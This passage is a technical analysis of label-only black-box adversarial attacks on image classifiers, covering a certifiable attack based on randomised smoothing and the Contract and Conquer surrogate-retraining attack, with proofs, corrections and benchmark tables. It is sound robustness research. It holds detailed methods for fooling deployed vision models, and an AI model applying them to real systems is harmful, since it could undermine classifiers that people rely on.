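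If a share s of random images would pass the test, 85 draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^85, which is 98.7 percent for s = 5 percent. But the attacker does not know s, which may be close to zero. The random-image version left about 11 percent of test images correctly classified on two of four CIFAR-10 networks and none on the other two. One possible explanation is that the first two networks gave nearly all random images the same label. The attack would then fail on images in that class, which make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10.

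### Moving the distribution towards x

Once a centre has passed the test with some room to spare, the attacker can move it closer to x. Hong and colleagues prove how far it can move before the success probability might drop below p. For Gaussian noise, the longest safe shift in the l2 norm is

s = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90 percent of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With q = 0.993, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the safe shift is about 0.30. Calculating it requires no further queries.

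The proof uses the worst case because the attacker knows that the misclassified region contains at least a share q of the original samples, but not where the region lies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, a shift lowers the region's share most if the region consists of the points where the shifted distribution is least dense relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, this is everything on one side of a flat border perpendicular to the shift, the side opposite to the shift's direction. Moving the centre by s then lowers the region's share from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − s/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. Setting this equal to p gives the formula.

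The four-pixel model has this kind of border. Suppose the attacker knows that the success probability is 0.992 at the centre, where the pixels sum to 1.88. For p = 0.9, the formula allows a shift of 0.028. If the attacker uses it to brighten every pixel by 0.014, the sum rises to 1.936 and exactly 90 percent of the samples are "dark", so no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the target. If the attacker instead uses the whole shift to brighten one pixel, the sum rises by only 0.028 and about 97 percent of the samples are still "dark".

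The argument comes from randomised smoothing, a method for certifying robustness. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a tight bound on how far an attacker can move the input in the l2 norm without changing this label. If p is 0.5, the formula for the safe shift becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(q), the usual certified radius.

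Hong and colleagues apply the guarantee to the property "the label is wrong" instead of "the label is correct". This works because the guarantee holds for any yes-or-no property of an input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out this general form. The attack's version also covers other continuous noise distributions. The attacker compares the original and shifted densities by simulation, which takes no queries.

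*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) offers a stronger kind of guarantee, that every point in a region is adversarial, for regions that can contain more than 10¹⁰⁰ points. Random queries alone cannot prove this for an arbitrary target, because any finite number of samples can miss a small area of correctly classified images.

### What converges

Hong and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, but only for the calculation of a single shift. The theorem assumes that a suitable centre has already passed the test, that the direction of the shift is fixed, and that the noise density decreases away from its centre. Under these assumptions, a binary search finds a shift length at which the guaranteed success probability equals p.

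The proof follows from continuity. With no shift, the guaranteed probability is q, which is at least p. As the shift grows, this probability approaches zero, so it must equal p at some shift. For Gaussian noise, the formula gives the length of that shift directly, so no search is necessary.

The theorem states its confidence as

(1 − α) · (1 − 2e^(−2NΔ²))²,

where Δ is the permitted error in each of the two simulated distributions. With N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.05, this is about 97 percent. With N = 50, the term 2e^(−2NΔ²) is 1.56, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that accuracy. The attacker can fix this by simulating more noise, again without querying the target. An error of Δ also means that the true success probability may be slightly below p, so the attacker should leave a margin.

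The theorem does not show that repeated shifts bring the centre close to x. The attack moves the centre straight towards x if the target misclassifies every sample in the batch. Otherwise, it looks for a direction that leads towards x and runs along the border between the labels. It stops when the bound reaches p, when the steps become very short, or after 72 shifts. In the main comparison with other attacks, σ was 0.025, p was 10 percent and each batch had 50 samples. The formula then limits each shift to about 0.06, so even 72 shifts bring the centre at most 4.3 closer to x, which is too little if the first phase ends much further away than that.

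### The noise is often larger than the shift

Each sample's perturbation combines the centre's offset from x with Gaussian noise. Before clipping to the permitted brightness range, the noise has an l2 length of about σ√d. For a photograph with d = 150,528, that is 9.7 when σ is 0.025 and 97 when σ is 0.25. Clipping shortens the noise somewhat but does not affect the guarantee, because the proof can treat clipping as part of the target. Even when σ is 0.025, the noise changes about a fifth of the values by more than 8 brightness steps.

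The next table gives results for p = 90 percent, with 500 or 1,000 samples per batch. An image counts as certified if the attack found a distribution that passed the test. The distances are averages in the l2 norm.

| Images | Noise σ | Certified | Batches | Centre to x | Sample to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 3.96 | 7.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 91.2% | 14.4 | 2.34 | 12.95 |
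| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 90.0% | 11.4 | 0.43 | 19.41 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 99.8% | 32.6 | 16.78 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 99.6% | 17.0 | 16.78 | 87.47 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 100.0% | 8.3 | 2.27 | 135.47 |

At σ = 0.25, the attack needed 17 batches on ImageNet, or between 8,500 and 17,000 queries per image. With more noise, it needed fewer batches and the centre ended up closer to x, but the samples were further from x. At σ = 0.5, the centre is almost the original image, so the noise causes most of the errors. The standard deviation of this noise is half the brightness range. That may make the picture hard for a person to recognise too, so a changed label is no longer clearly a misclassification.

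Hong and colleagues also tested the guarantee by drawing 1,000 fresh samples from each of four certified distributions. The measured success rates were consistent with the lower bounds.

### Success rates against other attacks

To compare with other attacks, Hong and colleagues used weaker guarantees and less noise, attacking 1,000 images from each dataset with p = 10 percent, σ = 0.025 and batches of 50. After certifying a distribution, the attacker could draw samples from it and query the model with them until one succeeded. If each sample succeeds with probability 10 percent, 44 samples give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The measured success rates therefore depend on this checking and can be far above the guaranteed 10 percent.

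The ImageNet target was a ResNet-18 that classified 67.9 percent of unaltered images correctly. The limit was 1,000 queries per image. SparseEvo is a label-only attack designed to change few pixels.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy after attack | Queries | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiable, surrogate start | labels | 1.4% | 148 | 13.74 |
| Certifiable, random start | labels | 0.0% | 603 | 33.14 |
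| HopSkipJumpAttack (l2) | labels | 11.4% | 255 | 22.21 |
| RayS | labels | 4.2% | 260 | 29.63 |
| SparseEvo | labels | 0.0% | 1,000 | 7.68 |
| Square Attack (l-infinity) | scores | 0.0% | 14 | 25.54 |

With a surrogate, the certifiable attack did well for a label-only method in 2024. But SparseEvo fooled the network on every image at about half the distance, and Square Attack needed far fewer queries because it used the network's scores. The distance limits also differed, since HopSkipJumpAttack had an l2 limit of 40, RayS and Square Attack had an l-infinity limit of 0.1, and the certifiable attack had no fixed limit.

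The attack was less successful against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples with an l-infinity limit. The surrogate version reduced accuracy from 80.9 to 21.2 percent, with 548 queries and a mean distance of 4.29. At the same mean distance, RayS reduced accuracy to 7.3 percent with 721 queries. The random-start version reduced it to 9.8 percent, but at a mean distance of 6.31.

In another test, Hong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images, as is usual for randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.25 for both the training noise and the attack, they certified a success probability of 90 percent for 87.2 percent of images. They conclude that smoothing could certify at most the remaining 12.8 percent. This doesn't follow, because a certificate covers only a given radius, and the attack's samples were on average 16.07 from the originals. For comparison, the ImageNet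 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 49 percent for changes smaller than 0.5. Such a certificate can hold even if the classifier mislabels images at a distance of 16.

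## Contract and Conquer: retraining a surrogate in a shrinking region

Chistyakova and Pautov published the Contract and Conquer attack in March 2026. It also needs only the target's labels, but it comes with a guarantee of success within a fixed number of iterations. The attacker finds an adversarial example for a surrogate and tries it on the target. If the example fails, the attacker retrains the surrogate on it and searches a smaller region. The guarantee doesn't require the target to be smooth or its decision regions to be convex. Its stated assumptions all concern the surrogate, which the attacker can inspect.

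### Learning from failed attacks

The retraining loop comes from *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Pautov co-wrote. The attacker sends a set of images to a target that returns scores, then trains a surrogate to reproduce those scores, a technique called distillation. Next, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting candidate to the target. If the candidate doesn't transfer, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's scores and trains the next surrogate.

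"Contract and Conquer" argues that a candidate must eventually transfer under three assumptions. It assumes that each surrogate gives every training image the target's label and comes within ε/4 of the target's scores, that the difference between the two models has a bounded gradient, and that the attack on the surrogate always succeeds. The proof uses the fact that infinitely many points in a bounded region cannot all stay at least a fixed distance apart. A new candidate must therefore eventually land close to an old one, where the surrogate has learned the target's scores, so the two models' scores must also be close at the new candidate. The proof shows that some finite number of iterations is enough, but gives no way to calculate that number.

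The proof also has a gap, because close scores guarantee equal labels only if the surrogate's top two scores are far enough apart, and the assumptions don't ensure this. Suppose there are two classes, ε is 0.1, and the target gives the correct class a score of 0.51 throughout the search region. Every surrogate can give the correct class slightly more than 0.5 at all the old candidates and slightly less than 0.5 at a new one. If these differences from 0.5 shrink as the candidates get closer together, the gradients stay bounded. All three assumptions then hold however long the search runs, yet the region contains no adversarial example.

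*Knowledge Distillation in Local-Region for Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Lukianov, Perminov and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop to targets that return only labels. It is by the same four researchers, with one name spelled differently. Contract and Conquer adds a minimum margin at every training point, which rules out the example with 0.51. It also adds a shrinking region, which makes it possible to calculate a bound.

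### The algorithm

Let z_0 be the original image x, and measure all distances in the l-infinity norm. Iteration j has five steps.

1. The attacker trains the surrogate S_j on every input for which the attacker has the target's label. At the start, these are x and a set of other images.
2. The attacker runs a white-box attack on S_j inside the permitted region and obtains a candidate z_j that S_j misclassifies. In the first iteration, the permitted region is the whole search region.
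3. The attacker sends z_j to the target. If the target gives it the same wrong label as the surrogate, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the attacker adds z_j and the target's label to the training set.
5. The attacker limits the next search to points within δ of x and within t · ‖z_j − z_(j−1)‖ of z_j.

The contraction factor t is between 0 and 1. The permitted region is centered on the latest candidate, not on x, and shrinks at each step. If t is 0.99 and the first candidate is 0.25 from x, the second must be within 0.2475 of the first, and the third within about 0.245 of the second.

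For the white-box attack, Chistyakova and Pautov use MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that adds momentum and takes several smaller steps. They take three steps, each a third of the current radius.

Each iteration uses only one query to the target, but it includes retraining a neural network, for up to 100 passes over the training data in the paper's experiments. Labelling the initial training set takes further queries, which the published algorithm's query counter omits because it falls only by one per iteration. After a success, an attacker with queries left can reduce δ and start again to look for an adversarial example closer to x.

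The four-pixel model illustrates the loop. Let x = (0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.48), δ = 0.05 and t = 0.99. The target labels an image "light" if its pixels sum to at least 2, and "dark" otherwise. Suppose the first surrogate uses only the first two pixels and labels an image "light" if they sum to at least 1.05. Darkening each of them by 0.03 lowers their sum from 1.10 to 1.04, so the surrogate labels the candidate "dark". But all four pixels still sum to 2.02, so the target labels it "light" and the attack fails.

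The next surrogate must also label this candidate "light". Suppose it labels an image "light" when the first three pixels sum to at least 1.50. In the failed candidate, they sum to 1.54. The attacker may change each pixel of that candidate by up to 0.0297, as long as it stays within 0.05 of its value in x. Darkening each of the first three pixels by another 0.015 brings their sum to 1.495 and the sum of all four to 1.975. Both models now label the image "dark", so the search ends after two queries.

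### Agreement at the queried points

For the attacks in the section on surrogate directions, the measure of a surrogate's quality is the cosine ρ between its gradient and the target's. In the four-pixel run, ρ rises from 0.71 for the first surrogate to 0.87 for the second. Contract and Conquer requires only that the surrogate agree with the target at every training point by a sufficient margin, and doesn't use ρ.

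Checking this agreement takes no further queries. If the surrogate gets a point wrong or is too uncertain about it, the attacker can train for longer or choose a larger network.

But agreement at a finite set of points gives little information about the target anywhere else. A surrogate can memorise every label and still have a gradient that is perpendicular or even opposite to the target's. The first surrogate in the four-pixel run agreed with the target at x, but its adversarial example still failed. The proof uses agreement only to prevent the surrogate from having adversarial examples very close to points it has learned to classify correctly.

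### The lemma and its bound

Lemma 3.4 of the March 2026 paper makes three assumptions about the surrogates.

- **Fitting:** at every training point, the surrogate gives the target's label with a half-margin above ε. The half-margin is half the gap between the highest and second-highest class probabilities.
- **Bounded gradients:** within the search region, moving the input by some l-infinity distance changes each of the surrogate's probabilities by at most γ times that distance. The same γ applies to all the surrogates.
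- **Successful attacks:** at every iteration, the white-box attack finds a point in the permitted region that the surrogate misclassifies.

Let n be the first iteration for which

t^(n−1) · δ ≤ ε/γ.

The lemma promises an adversarial example that transfers to the target by iteration n − 1 at the latest. Taking logarithms gives

n − 1 = ⌈ ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t) ⌉,

where the outer brackets again mean rounding up.

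Chistyakova and Pautov set t to 0.99 and δ to 0.25. They give no values for ε and γ, so this example uses 0.1 for ε and 100 for γ. The distance between successive candidates must then fall from 0.25 to 0.001, a factor of 250. Since ln 250 is 5.52 and ln(1/0.99) is 0.01005, this takes 550 contractions. The lemma therefore guarantees success within 550 iterations, and so within 550 queries after the initial training set.

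The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, although it can affect γ. The formula depends on the other quantities only through their logarithms. Halving δ saves 69 contractions, and multiplying γ by ten adds 229. The attacker can therefore use a very rough estimate of γ, whereas such an estimate would badly weaken a robustness certificate.

The simplest estimate multiplies the constants of the network's layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that this product is a valid upper limit in any of the usual norms, but Brau and colleagues note that it is typically far too high. If 18 layers each have a constant of 2, the product is 262,144. With ε = 0.1, the certified radius would then be only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at a point where the half-margin is 0.1. But using this value for γ in the lemma only raises the bound from 550 to 1,333 contractions.

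Finding one γ for the whole search is harder. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite constant, but that its value after training is unknown. Contract and Conquer trains a new surrogate in every iteration, and each may be steeper than the last. The attacker can cap the steepness by using layers with fixed limits, as in networks designed for certification.

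A fixed γ then restricts which labels the surrogate can fit. If two training points have different labels and half-margins above ε, the gap between the two classes' probabilities must change by more than 4ε from one point to the other. Each probability can change by at most γ times the distance between the points, so the gap can change by at most twice that. The points must therefore be more than 2ε/γ apart, or 0.002 for these numbers. If the target gives different labels to two training points closer than that, no surrogate can satisfy both the fitting and the gradient assumptions.

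### Why the surrogate's label cannot change nearby

The proof begins with the distance between successive candidates. The first is at most δ from x, and step 5 multiplies the permitted distance by at most t each time, so

‖z_j − z_(j−1)‖ ≤ t^(j−1) · δ.

In iteration n, this distance is at most ε/γ, so moving from z_(n−1) to z_n changes each of the surrogate's probabilities by at most ε. Since z_(n−1) is in the training set, its highest probability exceeds every other by more than 2ε. That probability remains the highest even if it falls by ε and another rises by ε, so S_n gives both points the same label.

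Suppose that S_n assigns z_(n−1) a probability of 0.65 for "dog" and 0.35 for "cat", so the half-margin is 0.15. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 100, a move of at most 0.001 leaves "dog" with at least 0.55 and "cat" with at most 0.45.

The surrogate's margin and gradient bound give it a robustness certificate like those in *LipNeXt*. The certified radius is at least ε/γ at every training point.

The lemma assumes differentiable surrogates, which excludes networks with ReLU units because of their kinks. This is easy to fix, since the argument needs only a bound on how fast the probabilities change, and a network with kinks can have one. Luo and colleagues explain how to define generalised gradients for such functions. The search region is convex, so it contains the straight segment between any two candidates, and a gradient bound that holds throughout the region holds along that segment.

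### From the surrogate to the target

The last step of the proof, which concludes that z_n transfers, is wrong. S_n gives z_n the same label as z_(n−1), and because z_(n−1) is a training point, this is the label that the target gave z_(n−1). But z_n transfers only if the target gives it this label too. The attacker has not yet queried z_n, and there is no assumption that the target gives nearby points the same label.

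The argument does prove that z_(n−1) was already an adversarial example. The attack on S_n succeeded, so S_n gives z_n a wrong label, and the target gave z_(n−1) the same wrong label.

The search continued past z_(n−1) because the algorithm requires both models to give the same wrong label. Suppose x shows a cat, the surrogate labels z_(n−1) "dog" and the target labels it "fox". The target has misclassified the image, but the algorithm counts the attempt as a failure. The next surrogate learns to label z_(n−1) "fox" and also labels the nearby z_n "fox". The target could label z_n "fox", "dog" or even "cat".

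This can happen with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or the 1,000 of ImageNet, but not with two classes, because then there is only one wrong label. In slides from May 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov add an explicit condition that the target's label must be wrong, but still require the surrogate to predict the same label.

Looking one iteration ahead can rescue the claim about z_n. If the target doesn't label z_n "fox", the next surrogate must fit two different labels at points no more than ε/γ apart. The fitting and gradient assumptions together rule this out because they require points with different labels to be more than 2ε/γ apart. So if both assumptions also hold for the next surrogate, z_n must transfer. But here the fitting assumption restricts the target's labels as well as the surrogate, and the attacker can't ensure it holds by training more carefully.

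A simpler repair is to stop as soon as the target gives any wrong label. Chistyakova and Pautov do not state the result in this form, but the same calculation proves it:

*If every surrogate satisfies the fitting and gradient assumptions, then either one of the first n − 1 candidates is an adversarial example for the target, or the attack on the surrogate fails by iteration n.*

To see why, suppose that neither has happened before iteration n. Then the target classified z_(n−1) correctly, so S_n has learned the correct label for that point with a half-margin above ε. S_n therefore gives the same label to every point within ε/γ of z_(n−1). The permitted region lies entirely within that distance, so it contains no adversarial example for the surrogate, and even a perfect white-box attack must fail.

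With the numbers above, either the attacker finds an adversarial example within 550 queries, or the attack on the surrogate fails by iteration 551. This holds for every target, regardless of how jagged its regions are or how many classes it has. If the attack on the surrogate keeps succeeding beyond iteration 551 without fooling the target, at least one surrogate must have violated the fitting assumption or exceeded γ.

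### What the successful-attack assumption contains

With the repaired statement, we can test the lemma on a target that labels every input in the search region correctly. The four-pixel model with δ = 0.01 is one, since no permitted change brings the sum below 2.04. The first surrogates may still have adversarial examples, because they were trained on few labels. The target labels each candidate "light", and the next surrogate must learn that label. With ε/γ = 0.001 and t = 0.99, the attack on the surrogate must fail by iteration 231. The successful-attack assumption is therefore false for this target, whatever white-box method the attacker uses.

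So the assumption about the white-box attack also guarantees that the target has an adversarial example and that the search will find one. If the other two assumptions hold and the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every iteration up to n, the repaired statement implies that an earlier candidate has already fooled the target.

The lemma holds for any t between 0 and 1. With t = 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, it guarantees success within two iterations. The second candidate must then lie within 0.0025 of the first, and the third within 0.000025 of the second. The guarantee reflects only how hard it is for a surrogate with bounded gradients to have an adversarial example so close to a correctly classified training point, and the search does not make the target more likely to misclassify those two candidates.

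An attacker can check without queries whether the attack on the surrogate has succeeded so far, but not whether it will keep succeeding. Before the search, the attacker therefore knows from the lemma the longest the loop can run, but not which way it will end.

### A failed attack on the surrogate is not a certificate

If the attack on the surrogate fails, the attacker learns very little about the target. By iteration 551, the permitted region has a radius of at most 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the original search region. The surrogate's certificate covers only this small region around the last candidate, and adversarial examples for the target may exist anywhere outside it.

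The search can fail even when the target has adversarial examples inside the small region. In the four-pixel run, suppose that t is 0.3 instead of 0.99. After the first failure, the second search may move each pixel by at most 0.009. The second surrogate uses only the first three pixels, whose sum is 1.54 and can fall only to 1.513. This is still above the surrogate's threshold of 1.50, so it labels every permitted image "light" and the attack on it fails. But darkening all four pixels of the failed candidate by 0.009 gives a total of 1.984, which the target labels "dark".

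The white-box attack may also fail when the surrogate does have an adversarial example in the permitted region, since three gradient steps can easily miss it. A complete verifier could determine whether the surrogate has one, but this would take much more computation and the result would still not apply to the target.

After 550 failed candidates, the attacker knows the target's labels only at those 550 points and at the initial training images. To infer the labels of the points in between, the attacker would need a limit on how fast the target's own scores can change, which the lemma does not assume.

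### Speed and reach

The certificates around the training points would limit the number of iterations even without contraction. As long as the target classifies every candidate correctly, each new candidate must be more than ε/γ from every earlier one, because the surrogate cannot misclassify anything closer. With δ = 0.25 and ε/γ = 0.001, dividing each pixel's permitted range into 500 intervals of length 0.001 splits the search region into 500^d cubes. Two candidates cannot lie in the same cube, so there can be at most 500^d candidates.

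For the four-pixel image, this bound is about 63 billion. For a colour photograph with d = 150,528, it has more than 400,000 digits. Contraction reduces the bound to 550 by excluding almost all of the search region, whether or not the excluded part contains adversarial examples.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, with x = 0 and δ = 1, ignoring the usual limits on brightness, and the target misclassifies only values between 0.9 and 1. The first surrogate has an adversarial example at z_1 = 0.3, which the target classifies correctly. With t = 0.5, the second candidate can be at most 0.15 further away, the third at most another 0.075, and so on. The highest possible values are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, and they approach 0.6 but never exceed it, so the search can't reach the target's adversarial examples even if it runs forever.

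If ε is 0.1 and γ is 2, the attack on the surrogate must fail by the fourth iteration, even though adversarial examples make up a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1. With two classes, a half-margin above 0.1 means that the correct class has a probability above 0.6 at z_3. For the fourth candidate to be misclassified, that probability would have to drop below 0.5 within 0.0375 of z_3. It would have to fall by more than 2.6 per unit of distance, but the limit is 2.

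In general, no candidate can be as far from x as

‖z_1 − x‖ / (1 − t).

This follows from summing the permitted steps, which form a geometric series. In the one-pixel example, the search can reach 0.9 only if t is above 2/3. With t = 0.8, a candidate can reach 0.9 in the fifth iteration at the earliest, and the lemma's bound rises from 5 to 14 contractions.

The next table shows how speed and reach depend on t when δγ/ε is 250. The last column gives the limit on the distance from x as a multiple of the distance to the first candidate. The search region also limits this distance to δ, which may be lower.

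| Contraction factor t | Contractions in the bound | Limit on distance from x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 550 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 5,519 | 1,000 |

For t close to 1, ln(1/t) is approximately 1 − t, so the bound is roughly the distance limit multiplied by ln(δγ/ε). An attacker who wants a distance limit ten times as large must allow for about ten times as many iterations.

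If the first candidate is at the edge of the search region, any other point in the region is at most 2δ away, so a fairly small t is enough to reach it. For example, t = 0.7 allows later steps totaling up to 2.33δ, with a bound of only 16 contractions.

With a larger t, a short step restricts the search less. The next radius depends on how far the candidate moved rather than how far it could have moved, so a single short step shrinks the region for the rest of the search. Suppose the second candidate in the one-pixel example is at 0.31, only 0.01 from the first. With t = 0.7, all later steps together cover less than 0.024, so the search stays below 0.34. With t = 0.99, they can cover almost 0.99, so the search can still reach the adversarial examples.

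Even then, the search may not go there. Each candidate is a point that the surrogate misclassifies, and the assumptions barely restrict where such points lie away from the training data. In the one-pixel example, the surrogate's next adversarial example could be below 0.31 in every iteration, so that the candidates drift back towards x. In an image with thousands of pixels, the candidates can miss the target's adversarial examples in far more directions. No choice of t ensures that the permitted region continues to contain one, and Chistyakova and Pautov explicitly assume that it does in their revised theorem of May 2026.

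## Contract and Conquer: the revised theorem and the experiments

The March 2026 lemma has no assumption that connects the two models at points the attacker has not yet queried. In a talk on 13 May 2026, Pautov presented a revised theorem that adds one. Chistyakova and Pautov now assume a limit on how fast the difference between the two models can change, the same kind of limit that Lukyanov and colleagues assumed in 2024. Combining this limit with contraction gives an explicit number of iterations.

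### The four assumptions

Let S_j − F be the list of differences between the surrogate's and the target's class probabilities at the same image. The theorem assumes the following for every iteration j.

1. The permitted region contains an adversarial example for the surrogate and one for the target.
2. Moving the input by some l-infinity distance within the search region changes each entry of S_j − F by at most γ times that distance.
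3. For at least one late candidate z_k from an earlier iteration, each of the surrogate's probabilities is within E/2 of the target's.
4. The attack fools the surrogate by a clear margin. At z_j, the surrogate's probability for some wrong class exceeds its probability for every other class by at least 2E.

The theorem then promises an adversarial example that transfers to the target within k̃ + 1 iterations, where

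k̃ = ⌈ ln( 2γδ / (E(1 − t)) ) / ln(1/t) ⌉.

For t = 0.99, δ = 0.25, E = 0.1 and γ = 100, the fraction inside the logarithm is 50,000. Its logarithm is 10.82, and dividing by 0.01005 gives 1,076.6. The bound is therefore 1,078 iterations, about twice the 550 from the March lemma.

### Why the labels agree

The slides give no proof, but the contraction supplies one. The step from z_(i−1) to z_i is at most t^(i−1) · δ long. The distance from z_k to any later candidate is therefore less than the sum of all the remaining steps,

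t^k · δ + t^(k+1) · δ + … = t^k · δ / (1 − t).

If k is at least k̃, this sum is at most E/(2γ). Over that distance, each entry of S_j − F changes by less than E/2. Each entry is at most E/2 in absolute value at z_k, so it is less than E in absolute value at z_j.

At z_j, the surrogate's top class leads every other class by at least 2E. The target's probability is less than E below the surrogate's for that class and less than E above it for any other, so the target has the same top class. For example, suppose E is 0.1 and the surrogate gives a photograph of a cat 0.62 for "dog" and 0.38 for "cat". The target must then give "dog" more than 0.52 and "cat" less than 0.48, so it also misclassifies the photograph.

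This argument establishes the target's label at z_j itself, which the March proof failed to do. It also closes the gap in the 2024 proof, where a target could give the correct class a score of 0.51 everywhere while every surrogate was fooled by a tiny margin. With E = 0.1 and two classes, the surrogate must now give the wrong class at least 0.60 at z_j. The target gives it 0.49, so the scores differ by at least 0.11, but the other assumptions require a difference of less than 0.1.

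The proof doesn't use the first assumption. A successful attack implies that the surrogate has an adversarial example, and the conclusion implies that the target has one. If the target labels the whole search region correctly, the first assumption is false, and the proof shows that the other three cannot all hold at iteration k̃ + 1.

If the surrogate always fits the previous candidate to within E/2, the bound falls from 1,078 iterations to 620, because only one step separates the well-fitted point from z_j and the factor 1/(1 − t) disappears from the formula. The other 458 iterations allow for less reliable training. By iteration 1,078, the steps are so short that a good fit at any one of the last 69 candidates is enough.

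### A limit on the target's gradient

The March lemma limited only the surrogate's gradient, which the attacker can control through the choice of layers. The new γ also depends on the target. If each model's probabilities change at a rate of at most 262,144, the figure for 18 layers with a constant of 2 each, then γ is at most 524,288 and the bound is 1,930 iterations. The logarithm keeps this number manageable, but no finite number of queries can confirm that the target's rate of change stays within such a limit.

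An attacker who receives scores can check two of the other assumptions without further queries. The target's recorded scores show how well the surrogate fits each old candidate, and the surrogate's output gives the margin at the new one. In the slides *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in machine learning"), Pautov (2025) had already discussed whether the assumptions of the 2024 theorem can be met. He noted that experiments can check some of them, and that some restrict the class of functions the theorem covers.

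Label-only access causes a more basic problem. The theorem subtracts the target's output from a list of probabilities, but the slides define a label-only target as one that returns a class number. Replacing the number with a list that has 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others makes the subtraction possible. In the four-pixel model, this list is (1, 0) for "light" and (0, 1) for "dark", and it jumps when the sum of the pixels crosses 2, however small the change. The surrogate's probabilities change smoothly, so S_j − F also jumps, and no finite γ is large enough for every step across the border. Any search region that contains x and an adversarial example also contains such a border, so with this definition of F, the first two assumptions contradict each other.

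Ignoring the border when calculating γ does not help. The target's list is constant everywhere else, so γ bounds the surrogate's own gradient. The theorem then adds nothing to the repaired March lemma: if the target classified z_k correctly, the attack on the surrogate must fail.

F could also stand for hidden scores that the target computes but does not return. The proof then works, but the attacker cannot check the surrogate's fit at z_k, and training on labels may make that fit worse. For example, a failed candidate close to the border might have a hidden score of 0.51 for "cat". Training on the label "cat" pushes the surrogate's probability towards 1, but the theorem requires it to be between 0.46 and 0.56.

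The assumptions also become harder to satisfy together late in the search. Suppose the target classified candidate 1,077 correctly and the next surrogate fits that candidate to within 0.05. The surrogate's probability for the wrong class can then exceed its probability for the correct class by at most 0.1 at candidate 1,077, but must exceed it by at least 0.2 at candidate 1,078. The two images differ by at most 5 millionths in any pixel, so one of the surrogate's probabilities must change at an average rate of about 10,000 per unit of distance between them. With γ = 100, the target's probability for the same class must also change at that rate, to within about 1 percent.

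After 414 contractions, each new candidate differs from the last by less than one of the 255 brightness steps, a change too small for ordinary image files to record. If a service rounds its inputs to whole steps, its scores also jump, so again no finite γ exists.

In March, Chistyakova and Pautov described the conditions as "mild assumptions on the surrogate model". The May slides list bounded gradients, the existence of adversarial examples and successful training as limitations.

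### Results on 100 images per setting

The March paper tests the attack in eight settings, which combine two targets (the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B), two datasets (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and two kinds of access (label-only and score-based). For each setting, Chistyakova and Pautov randomly chose 100 test images that the target classified correctly. Target accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 80.1 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 96.9 percent for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network.

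Contract and Conquer succeeded on every image in all eight settings. The table compares its mean l-infinity distance with that of one other attack per setting. GeoDA, which uses labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the border, came closest among the label-only attacks.

| Images | Target | Access | Contract and Conquer: distance | Queries | Other attack | Its success rate | Its distance |
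|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | labels | 0.153 | 488 | GeoDA | 100% | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | labels | 0.165 | 489 | GeoDA | 100% | 0.190 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | labels | 0.061 | 291 | GeoDA | 96% | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | labels | 0.070 | 490 | GeoDA | 94% | 0.071 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | scores | 0.122 | 490 | Square Attack | 98% | 0.250 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | scores | 0.144 | 489 | Square Attack | 26% | 0.250 |
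| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | scores | 0.056 | 291 | Square Attack | 82% | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | scores | 0.050 | 490 | Square Attack | 85% | 0.250 |

A hundred successes in a hundred attempts imply a true success rate above 97 percent with 95 percent confidence. The distances are large, however. On ImageNet, the most altered value typically changed by 31 to 42 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the Frank-Wolfe experiments allowed about 13.

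Contract and Conquer's lead over GeoDA is small. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet it is 0.027, with a standard error of about 0.012 if we treat the two sets of distances as independent. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10 it is only 0.001. In the l2 norm, PAR, an attack designed for vision transformers, did better against ViT-B on ImageNet. It also succeeded on every image, with a mean distance of 38.8 and 322 queries, compared with 49.3 and 489 for Contract and Conquer.

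The success rates of the label-only attacks are not directly comparable. Chistyakova and Pautov write that they fixed the initial search region for all methods, but several competing attacks produced images far outside it. Against ViT-B on ImageNet, the mean l-infinity distances for HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT and PAR ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. The 100 percent success rates reported for these attacks must include images at distances well above δ.

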